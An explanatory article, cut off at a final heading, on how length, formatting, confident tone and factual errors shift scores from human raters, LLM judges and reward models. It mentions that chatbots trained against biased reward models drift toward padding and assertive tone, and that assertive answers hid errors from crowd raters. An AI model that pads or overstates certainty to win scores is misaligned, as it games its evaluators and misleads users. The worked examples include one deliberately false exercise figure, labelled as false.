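# How changes in an answer's content and style shift the scores of human and LLM judges

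## What is open-ended evaluation, and who does the judging?

Open-ended evaluation is the scoring of responses to questions that have no single correct answer. A request for a travel plan or for advice on sleeping better has many acceptable responses, so a program can't mark them against an answer key as it can with a multiple-choice test. A reader has to decide how good each response is. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on these judgments to compare and train models.

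Scores depend on more than quality. A judge may prefer the longer of two responses, or the one that sounds more confident, even when it is no better. Researchers test for this by changing one thing about a response, such as a fact, its length or its tone, and measuring how much the score changes.

Before LLM judges, researchers who wanted an automatic score used metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which date from the early 2000s and measure how much wording a response shares with a reference text. These metrics have some use in translation, because translations of the same sentence tend to resemble each other. But two good packing lists for Iceland may share little wording, and a response that copies the reference but adds a "not" can reverse its meaning while keeping nearly all of its wording. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists these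 metrics' poor performance on open-ended text among the reasons for the turn to LLM judges.

### People, prompted models and reward models

Human raters remain the reference point. Some evaluations hire experts, and others collect votes from the public. The best-known public evaluation is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models side by side, and vote for one response, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site had gathered over 3 million votes by April 2025.

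Crowd votes are cheap to collect, but the voters are somewhat careless. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had graduate students re-judge a sample of votes without knowing which model wrote which answer. The students had to check facts with a search engine, and each pair of answers took them three to five minutes. Two of these experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90% of comparisons, while the crowd agreed with an expert in 73% to 83%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Some false statements therefore go unnoticed in the human votes that often serve as the standard for evaluating machine judges.

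An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score a response or choose the better of two. The prompt contains the question, the response or responses, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer. The model returns a score or a choice, often with a written explanation. It is faster and cheaper than human raters, and changing the criteria only requires editing the prompt.

A reward model also reads a response and returns a score, but it learns its criteria from examples. These examples, called preference labels, are pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Training adjusts the reward model until the preferred responses tend to get the higher scores. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, compared reward models with other judges by having each model score the two responses separately and counting the higher-scored response as its choice. Reward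 models matter most in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a chatbot so that the reward model scores its responses higher. If the reward model overvalues length, the chatbot will tend to become long-winded.

### From single verdicts to ratings

A pointwise score rates one response on its own, for example from 1 to 10. A pairwise comparison picks the better of two responses, sometimes allowing a tie. Comparing every pair of *n* models takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 match-ups, so 20 models need 190, whereas pointwise scoring needs only 20 sets of scores. But a judge that gives two good essays an 8 each may still be able to pick the better one when it sees them together. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) noted both points in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and warned that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

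An LLM judge's scores do not always agree with its direct comparisons. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) observe in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may give one response a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when comparing them directly. A judge may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

People's absolute standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the mean share was 17.1%. In fourteen pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. People's preferences between the two models hardly changed, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes was flat. Better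 models had come out in the meantime, and voters had apparently come to expect more. A "both are bad" vote is an absolute judgment, like a pointwise score, so human pointwise scores from different years probably don't mean quite the same thing.

The simplest summary of many comparisons is the win rate, the share that a model wins. It depends on the opposition: 70% against weak models may be less impressive than 50% against strong ones. Rating systems correct for that. The best known comes from chess, where Arpad Elo devised it, and it turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score:

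$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings of models A and B, and $E_A$ is the share of comparisons that A is expected to win, counting a tie as half a win. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25})$, or about 64%, and a lead of 200 gives about 76%. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating would not change any prediction. A rating therefore measures how a model compares with the others, but not whether any of them is good.

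The Elo system updates ratings after each game, in proportion to the surprise. With a step size of 32 points, a favourite with a 100-point lead gains about 12 points by winning and loses about 20 by losing. That suits chess players, who improve and decline. A fixed model does neither, and Elo's running totals depend on the order in which the votes happened to arrive. Chatbot Arena therefore moved to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits one coefficient $\xi$ per model to all the votes at once. The probability that model $m$ beats model $m'$ is

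$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

This is the Elo curve in other units, and multiplying a difference in $\xi$ by about 174 converts it to Elo points. Chiang and colleagues switched to these coefficients because they are better for statistical estimation. Like Elo, the model places everything on a single scale, so it averages over any cycles in a judge's preferences. Reward models usually learn from preference labels through the same formula, with their scores for the two responses in place of the two coefficients.

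A rating also depends on who voted. In the sample that the graduate students re-judged, GPT-4-Turbo beat the much weaker Llama-2-13B in 81% of the crowd's verdicts, while the two experts preferred it in 87% and 89% of theirs. Under the Elo formula, those win rates correspond to rating gaps of roughly 250, 330 and 370 points. The sample was small, but the crowd and the experts judged the same responses.

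### Noise, bias and agreement

If a judge scores the same response five times and returns 6, 8, 7, 7 and 6, the variation is random error, and averaging more scores reduces its effect. If the judge also adds half a point to every response with bullet points, that is systematic error, or bias, and averaging doesn't remove it. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, apply the vocabulary of social-science measurement to LLM judges. Random error lowers reliability, the consistency of repeated scores. Systematic error lowers validity, the degree to which scores measure what they should, which here is quality. A judge that gave every response a 7 would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because its scores wouldn't reflect differences in quality.

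Some working judges have a milder form of this problem. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges, including frontier models from early 2026. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, with a test–retest reliability above 0.95, but both favoured answers in one position. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a judge without position bias would choose the first answer 50% of the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate differed from 50% by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 12.5.

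The usual evidence that a judge is valid is agreement with people. A raw percentage overstates it, because two judges agree now and then by luck. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge assigned verdicts at random while keeping its overall mix of verdicts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two judges agree on 85% of responses and each passes half of them, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. If each judge instead passes 90%, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa drops to 0.17.

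The result that did most to spread LLM judges came from Zheng and colleagues in 2023. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, and collected responses from six models. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then chose between pairs of these responses. On the first turn, excluding ties, the raw agreement rate was 85% between GPT-4 and humans and 81% between two humans. When ties were included, and GPT-4's verdict was counted as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the responses, the rates were 66% and 63%, where guessing would score 33%. Many of the pairs were also easy to judge, because the six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. Agreement ranged from about 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for models that differed widely in quality.

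LLM judges' agreement with MT-Bench's human voters has barely changed in three years, even though the models have improved. Norman and colleagues measured between 79% and 85% agreement on MT-Bench's non-tied comparisons for all 21 judges, with kappas from 0.38 to 0.51. They present the drop from percentage to kappa as a correction for chance, but part of it probably comes from ties, which the percentages exclude and the kappas seem to include. The 2023 figures give an idea of how much ties matter. Without ties, 85% agreement against a chance level of 50% gives a kappa of 0.70, while with ties, 66% against 33% gives 0.49. On JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness, the same 21 judges ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The stronger models are clearly better at identifying correct answers, but this hardly shows in their agreement with MT-Bench's voters.

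Two judges can also agree because they share a bias. Suppose their scores are $s_1 = q + b + e_1$ and $s_2 = q + b + e_2$, where $q$ is quality, $b$ is a bonus that both give for length, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are each judge's own noise. If these four parts are independent and have equal variance, adding the bonus raises the correlation between the judges' scores from 0.50 to 0.67 but lowers each judge's correlation with quality from 0.71 to 0.58.

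LLM judges can also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two differently built kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Of the eight LLM judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), five agreed more closely with one another than with the remaining three. Adding judges to a panel may therefore help less than their number suggests.

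People and machines may also share a bias. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple predictors that use only surface features of two responses (length, punctuation, formatting and short runs of characters). These predictors matched 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge could therefore reach a good part of its agreement with human voters by considering form alone. This does not prove that the voters were biased, because longer or tidier responses may have been better on average.

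### One answer in five versions

Suppose someone asks whether exercise helps with stress. A plain response, which will serve as the base response for the others, might read:

> Exercise can reduce stress for many people. The World Health Organization advises adults to get at least 150 minutes of moderate activity a week, and brisk walking counts.

A padded version nearly doubles the length and adds no information:

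> Exercise can reduce stress for many people, which is to say that many people can feel less stressed when they exercise. The World Health Organization advises adults to get at least 150 minutes of moderate activity a week, and brisk walking counts, so time that an adult spends walking briskly goes towards the 150 minutes.

A bulleted version keeps almost every word:

Exercise can reduce stress for many people. The World Health Organization advises adults to get at least 150 minutes of moderate activity a week, and brisk walking counts.

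An overconfident version:

> Exercise reduces stress, without question. The World Health Organization advises adults to get at least 150 minutes of moderate activity a week, and brisk walking absolutely counts.

And a version with one false fact:

> Exercise can reduce stress for many people. The World Health Organization advises adults to get at least 50 minutes of moderate activity a week, and brisk walking counts.

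The false version should score lowest. It differs from the plain one by a single digit, but a reader who trusted it might stop at a third of the recommended amount. The overconfident version should also score below the plain one, because dropping "can" and "for many people" turns a possible benefit for many into a certain benefit for everyone. The padded version should score no higher than the plain one, and a judge who values the reader's time could fairly score it slightly lower.

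The bulleted version should score the same as the plain one if the criterion is accuracy, but a slightly higher score is defensible if the criterion includes ease of reading. Chen and colleagues argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that whether an edit should change the verdict depends on the criterion, not on the size of the edit. Researchers call giving the same score when only irrelevant features change invariance. Sensitivity to substance means giving a different score when the content gets better or worse, even if the edit is as small as the missing digit here.

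## How can an experiment separate the effect of style from the effect of content?

Comparing the average scores of existing long and short answers can't alone show whether a judge overvalues length, because long answers usually differ from short ones in other ways too. Suppose a judge ignores length and gives one point for every correct fact. If the long answers contain five correct facts on average and the short ones three, the long answers will score two points higher on average, and the judge will wrongly appear biased towards length.

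*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using LLMs to rate requests written by language learners, tests whether LLM scores rise more with length than human scores do. Polite requests tend to include supporting phrases, so more appropriate requests also tend to be longer. In the tutorial's simulated data, length had a correlation of 0.38 with human scores and 0.56 with LLM scores. The tutorial subtracts the human score from the LLM score for each request and checks whether the difference grows with length. It grew by 0.23 points for every 9.5 extra words. This test is useful when human scores are available, but with real data it couldn't show whether the LLM gives higher scores for the extra words themselves or for something else in longer requests that human raters undervalue.

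A cleaner approach is to edit the answers. The quantity to estimate is the mean change in score when one attribute of an answer changes and everything else stays fixed. Statisticians call this the average treatment effect (ATE), and Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, write it for reward models as

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))]$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $Y(1)$ is an answer with the attribute, $Y(0)$ is the same answer without it, and $R$ is the score. Sorting existing answers by whether they have the attribute estimates a different quantity, the mean score of those that have it minus the mean score of those that don't. Collecting more answers doesn't reduce the difference between the two quantities.

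An existing answer comes in only one version, so someone has to write a second one to compare it with. How they write it determines what the experiment measures. Reber and colleagues point out that "make this more helpful" and "make this more helpful by adding relevant information" are different instructions, so an experiment using one measures a different attribute from an experiment using the other.

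### Writing the other version

The safest edit changes something that accompanies the answer and leaves the answer itself unchanged. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) gave LLM judges identical documents under filenames that attributed them to a person or to various language models. Changing the filename typically shifted the score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Since the rest of the prompt came from a fixed template, only the filename could have caused a consistent difference. The same method works for a citation or a closing remark, but not for tone or length, which are properties of the whole text.

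Templates can also separate causes that normally occur together. An LLM judge might favour its own answers because they are better or because they are identified as its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) varied the displayed author independently of the real one, using texts of matched quality. In an analysis excluding two judges with poor discrimination, the coefficient was 0.47 for the displayed label and 0.08 for the real author, the latter too small to distinguish from zero.

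Simple rules offer nearly as much control over changes inside the text. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) used rules that introduced typos and informal spellings or collapsed punctuation, but never added, removed or reordered a content word. Some LLM judges that were asked to detect social bias still switched from a neutral verdict to one that pointed towards bias, and content is unlikely to explain the switch.

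Hand edits can also change content. A person who changes 150 minutes of exercise to 50 knows that nothing else in the answer changed. But hand edits take time, so researchers may use very few texts. *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* reviewed social-science experiments that use texts as treatments. Of 29 survey experiments, 97% used a single text per condition, and in 66% an unmeasured feature of the text could have confounded the effect of the feature being studied. With one text per condition, the result may depend more on the particular text than on the attribute being studied.

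Most recent experiments use an LLM to rewrite the text. This is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. The LLM is usually told to change one attribute and nothing else, but models are much better at changing that attribute than at keeping everything else the same.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured one unwanted change, a shift in how certain a text sounds. Five language models paraphrased 397 one-sentence scientific findings or rewrote them in the style of a New York Times report. The models also paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports or simplified them for a patient. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each output or its source expressed more certainty, seeing each pair in both orders. In a check with 129 human annotators, its verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the human consensus, compared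 with 0.34 for the average annotator. The annotators agreed only weakly with one another, so the exact percentages below are somewhat uncertain.

Models often change the certainty of a claim when they paraphrase it, though the task gives them no reason to. This happened to the scientific findings in 37.5% of outputs from GPT-5.4-nano, the most faithful model on this task, and in 64% from Llama 3.3 70B. With news-style rewriting, the figure reached 75%. Certainty changed less often in the radiology sentences, in 24% to 38% of paraphrases. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In one radiology example, the original listed a lung disease as a possible explanation, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase named it as the cause. Instructing models to preserve certainty reduced these changes but didn't eliminate them.

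A researcher who asks an LLM for a padded version of an answer may get one that is also more confident, and either change could then raise the score. Asking another LLM to check the rewrites may not catch this. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested how well seven LLM judges detect small edits that make a claim overreach. The judges were best at detecting edits that widened a claim's scope, such as a stronger quantifier (detection score 0.445), and worst at detecting removed hedges (0.210). Overall, they detected widened claims better than strengthened ones whether the edit lengthened or shortened the sentence, though the gap was about half as large for shortened sentences.

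Sometimes the rewriter malfunctions. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of true and false answers in Turkish and English, written with an LLM's help. The calls that wrote the answers had the same output limit as the calls that judged them, which cut one model's false answers to a few words. The damaged set produced a statistically robust cross-lingual effect of 32 points. Anyone who read a handful of the answers would probably have noticed the mistake, which no significance test would have caught.

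### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues accept that LLM rewrites will be imperfect and try to make the imperfections cancel. Their method is called RATE, for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. To measure the effect of bullet points, for example, it takes an answer without bullets and proceeds as follows:

1. An LLM rewrites the answer to add bullets, with an instruction to change nothing else.
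2. The same LLM rewrites the result to remove the bullets, again with an instruction to change nothing else.
3. The judge or reward model scores both rewrites, and the researcher subtracts the score of the second from the score of the first. The original answer's score drops out.

Suppose the original scores 6.0, the bulleted rewrite 7.5 and the rewrite without bullets 6.9. The bulleted rewrite scores 1.5 more than the original, but the bullets don't account for all of that difference. The rewrite without bullets scores 0.9 more than the original, which has no bullets either, so something else about being rewritten, perhaps better grammar or a firmer tone, must have added the 0.9 points. Both rewrites presumably share that benefit, so the effect of the bullets is 7.5 − 6.9 = 0.6.

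For answers that start with bullets, the LLM instead removes the bullets and then restores them. The average treatment effect weights the two groups by size. If 60 answers started without bullets and have a mean effect of 0.6, while 40 started with them and have a mean effect of 1.1, the average treatment effect is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.8. The two groups' effects may well differ, because an answer written around its bullets could lose more without them than a plain answer gains from them.

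Reber and colleagues tested RATE by measuring the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o corrects typos when it rewrites a review, even if nobody asks it to. One review, with typos in 30% of its words, had a reward of −7.6. Its first rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6, so comparing the original with this rewrite makes starting with a vowel appear to lower the reward by two points. The second rewrite started with a vowel again, still had no typos, and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate and the simple comparison of existing reviews both moved further from zero as the typos increased, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

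Another test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model to check whether length made a review's score more positive. The researchers resampled the reviews so that positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. This planted correlation showed up as an effect of length in the simple comparison, while RATE's estimate again stayed near zero. A single rewrite also did fairly well, though its estimate became slightly negative as the correlation grew.

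When Reber and colleagues tested several high-ranking reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length than RATE did. They suggest that much of the reported "length bias" of reward models may come from how people measured it. One of the models had been trained specifically to reduce length bias, and by RATE's estimate it had improved less than it first appeared.

RATE's proof that the errors cancel rests on two assumptions, and both can fail. One is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Typo correction satisfies this, because GPT-4o fixes typos whether it is adding an attribute or removing one. But when the attribute is length, a model may add an example as it lengthens an answer and cut a caveat as it shortens one. The two rewrites then differ in content as well as length, and subtracting one's score from the other's leaves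 the effect of the content difference in the estimate.

Changes in certainty could cause a similar problem. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase the same text repeatedly. For scientific findings, most of the shift in certainty came with the first paraphrase. That suits RATE, because its second rewrite would sound about as certain as its first. But medical sentences kept getting more confident. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. If a RATE rewriter did the same, its second rewrite would sound more confident than its first, and a judge's preference for confidence would bias the estimated effect of bullets. Belem and colleagues studied paraphrases, not attribute edits, so how often this happens with RATE is an open question.

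RATE also assumes additivity, meaning that the score is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the target attribute and whatever the rewriter leaves alone, and another that depends on whatever else it changes. Suppose a judge rewards bullets only in messy answers, where they add some order. RATE compares two texts that an LLM has already rewritten and tidied, so its estimate would be near zero, even though bullets would raise the score of many answers that people write themselves. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that the method can work under some conditions, and that only someone's judgment can establish whether a rewrite is a good counterfactual.

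### Skew and miscalibration

An average effect of 0.6 doesn't say how often the judge's choice changes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, build their pairs with RATE and then count choices. In each pair, one response has an amplified feature, such as extra length or jargon, and the other is the base response. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the amplified version:

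$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the model prefers the amplified version in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise. Three people also judge each pair, and $h_i$ records their majority choice in the same way. The average of $h_i$ is the human skew. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which model and majority disagree:

$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

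People might prefer the longer version in the first five of ten pairs and the shorter version in the other five, while a model does the opposite. The model then disagrees with people on every pair, so the miscalibration rate is 100%. But both have a skew of 50%, so comparing only the skews would suggest that length affects both in the same way. Perhaps people prefer extra length when it explains something, while the model prefers it when it doesn't.

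Unequal skews limit how often a model and people can agree. If the model prefers the longer version in 80% of pairs and people prefer it in 50%, they must disagree on at least 30% of pairs and could disagree on as many as 70%. Bharadwaj and colleagues report both rates for this reason, and found an average miscalibration of 39.4% across their five features.

That figure is hard to interpret alone, because people also disagree with each other. Suppose 60% of people prefer one version of every pair and 40% prefer the other. The majority of a panel of three drawn from this population will side with the 60% about 65% of the time, and two such panels would disagree on about 46% of pairs. A model that always picked the more popular version would still have a miscalibration rate of 35%. Since no model can reach zero when opinion is closely divided, a second human panel would be a fairer comparison.

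Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human judgments on only 100 pairs for each feature, so a human skew of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Skew also doesn't measure how strong a preference is. A reward model that scored the amplified version 0.01 points higher in every pair would have a skew of 100%.

### Which preferences count as bias?

Researchers disagree about what an unbiased judge would do with these pairs. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) states the more common standard, invariance, as an equation:

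$$\mathbb{E}[s(\mathcal{T}(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)]$$

In this formula, $x$ is the judge's input, $s$ is the score, and $\mathcal{T}$ is any change that preserves the answer's factual content and logical structure. Any significant departure from equality counts as bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead use a human baseline, which requires the judge's skew to be close to people's and its choices to match theirs. If people prefer the bulleted version in 70% of pairs, a judge that also prefers it in 70% of pairs is biased under the invariance standard, but its skew exactly matches the human baseline.

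The main objection to invariance is that presentation is part of quality. A recipe with twelve steps is easier to follow as a numbered list than as a paragraph, even if both contain the same facts, so a judge that prefers the list may be judging usefulness well. The objection matters when judges score helpfulness, but little when they score accuracy.

The human baseline avoids the objection by letting readers decide how much presentation should count, but it also makes their mistakes part of the standard. Crowd voters on Chatbot Arena overlooked factual errors that more careful graders caught, and a judge that copied those voters would count as well calibrated. A question may also have several reasonable ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* examines what happens when raters must choose only one. People and LLMs may choose differently in such cases, which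 can heavily distort estimates of how good a judge is. Some of the model error measured by a miscalibration rate could come from this forced choice.

Invariance is probably the better standard for accuracy scores, while the human baseline is probably better for readability and tone, provided the human raters had enough time and knowledge to judge properly. The researcher should state which standard applies before looking at the scores. Otherwise, they could interpret the same preference for lists as either bias or good taste, depending on which suits the paper.

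Another weakness of invariance is that a judge can satisfy it by giving every answer a 7. A judge that adds 0.3 points for bullets and subtracts 2 points for a false fact fails the invariance test but is clearly more useful. A test of style therefore needs to be paired with a test of substance, using answers that really differ in quality.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) included such a test. Its judges rated answers already known to be right or wrong, without seeing the correct answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, the right answers averaged 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32. This gap of 1.59 points is a reference for the size of other effects on that scale. For instance, if adding bullets raised scores by 0.4 points, that effect would be about a quarter of the gap between right and wrong answers.

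Without a unit like this, judges that use only a small part of the scale seem less affected by style than they are. A judge that marks everything between 6 and 8 will usually show smaller style effects than one that marks from 1 to 10, but the effects may change its rankings just as much. The filename effects of 0.1 to 0.2 points are only 1% to 2% of the scale, but *Same Text, Different Filename* notes that they are not small compared with the spread of the marks.

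### Effects that come from the scale or the order

Even with perfect pairs, the rating scale can create a difference that the judge doesn't have. Suppose a judge would add one point for bullets to any answer, but its scale stops at 5:

| Answers | Score without bullets | Score with bullets, if the scale had no top | Recorded score | Recorded gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
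| Strong | 4.6 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The judge treats both groups alike, yet the weak answers appear to gain 0.6 points more than the strong ones. If people wrote the weak answers and a language model wrote the strong ones, a reader could mistake this difference for a bias in favour of human writers.

Subtracting one gain from another like this is called difference-in-differences, and it removes anything that affects both groups equally. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) used it on scientific papers that had received both human and LLM-assisted reviews. The LLM-assisted reviews gave higher ratings than the human ones, by 0.340 points for papers written with LLM help and 0.244 points for papers written without it. The difference of 0.096 points is weak evidence that LLM-assisted reviews favour papers written with LLM help (p = 0.058). Even if the evidence for a difference of that size were stronger,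 it would still be necessary to check whether the limits of the rating scale had affected it, because papers already rated near the top have less room to rise.

*Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (Yamauchi, 2020) makes the more basic criticism that the points on many rating scales have an order but no fixed distance between them. Going from "poor" to "fair" need not be the same improvement as going from "good" to "excellent", so subtracting one rating from another has no clear meaning. *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (Lee and Lee, 2025) reviews the alternatives for outcomes with a limited range and recommends Poisson or logit models, depending on the type of outcome.

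The bottom of a scale causes the same problem. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, scored its conversations with two LLM judges and subtracted control scores from treatment scores. One judge gave the controls an average of 0.289. The other rarely gave a zero and averaged 1.207 for the controls, which left less room for the treatment to raise the score. In one set of 24 tests, 22 effects were significant with the first judge and 12 with the second, and seven changed sign between judges. The two judges still ranked the chatbots in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98, so the ranking is far more trustworthy than the size of any effect.

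Human ratings have ceilings too. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of whether personalised AI scenarios make policy risks feel closer, notes that a person who chooses 5 on a five-point scale may hold a stronger view than 5 can express. In its second study, the scenarios raised the share of people at the maximum by 7 to 11 percentage points on every attitude question. The researchers refitted the data with a Tobit model, which treats a score at either end of the scale as a limit rather than an exact value. The estimated effects became larger, so the ceiling had been lowering the original estimates.

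A ceiling on the scale can also make noise look like an effect. If a judge consistently gives an excellent answer the top score of 5, and an irrelevant addition to the prompt makes its scores less stable, the scores can only move down. The mean then falls even though the judge doesn't think the answer is worse. A drop from near the top of the scale is therefore weak evidence of a real effect until someone has also tested answers that score lower.

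In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, either with no background information or with a note that gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was random and always below 4. The note lowered ratings by about a quarter of a point on average, and by 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Since the texts never changed, their content can't explain the drop. The limit on the top score probably can't either, because the researchers chose texts that were competent but not exceptional. In a separate classification task, which has no top score, a note with a wrong earlier label switched about 10% of correct judgments to that label.

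Pairwise comparisons have no ceiling on scores, but the order of the answers can affect the verdict. If a judge picks the second answer in 60% of equally good pairs, and the experimenter always puts the longer answer second, the results will appear to show a 60% preference for length. The standard remedy is to show each pair in both orders and either average the results or count the pair as a tie if the verdict changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the more accurate of its eight judges changed their verdicts less often when the order changed, but all eight still changed some, so the precaution is still necessary with better models.

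Order effects can be as large as the effect under study. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five recent models to judge job, loan and medical cases that differed only in the person's name. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, and no planned demographic comparison, including this one, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

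Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reported a false effect because they were comparing different job applications. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of the applications, ratings for Black applicants appeared to shift by −0.32 points. In that subset, the Black and white names were on different applications, and those with Black names had scored lower from the start. When they compared the same applications for both groups, the shift shrank to −0.01. The same error can occur in a style experiment if the padded and plain answers come from different questions.

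The two researchers tested how small an effect their method could detect by adding effects of known size to the medical rankings. They estimated an added difference of 0.50 places as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller estimate included zero. If an experiment like this finds no bias, it can rule out a large one, but a bias of a tenth of a place could still exist.

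## Does a confident tone hide errors from human raters and LLM judges?

Checking a claim takes longer than noticing how certain it sounds, so a hurried rater may judge accuracy by tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this in two experiments with crowdworkers. They paid workers £0.60 for each pair of answers checked for errors. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. The graduate students who re-judged Chatbot Arena votes took longer than that just to choose a winner.

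The first experiment measured how much factual errors affect ratings of overall quality. It used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by four language models and by people. One group of workers marked each response for ten types of error. Another group rated its quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

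Raters may have cared about the truth even though factual errors had a low estimated weight in their scores. Workers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, and noise in the error marks makes the estimated effect too small. The weight would also be low if raters failed to notice errors.

The same experiment included answers that a model had written for a different request. The instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request, so an accurate guide to pruning roses should count as factually correct even if the user had asked about bicycles. Workers nevertheless marked the mismatched answers as factually wrong more often. They also reported more internal contradictions in them, although whether an answer contradicts itself does not depend on the request. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects the ratings of separate qualities.

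### What the crowd missed in assertive answers

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues put hidden style instructions before the requests. The four instructions were to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive, to use simple language, and to use complex language. A baseline had no style instruction. Five models wrote 1,500 outputs, and the researchers collected 7,200 annotations. Separate groups of workers rated quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each answer was.

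The hidden instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made. The researchers therefore checked 300 examples for each error type themselves and used their own marks as an estimate of the true rate. These are the two sets of factual error rates:

| Version of the answers | Crowd's rate | Researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
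| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The crowd reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of their rate in assertive ones. Inconsistencies with the request followed the same pattern.

Complex language did not hide factual errors in this way. The gap between the crowd's and the researchers' rates was smaller for complex answers (4.4% versus 18.6%) than for simple ones (5.1% versus 25.0%).

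Quality ratings correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of causation is unclear, since good answers may sound more assertive. They also present preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

### Separating the tone from the errors

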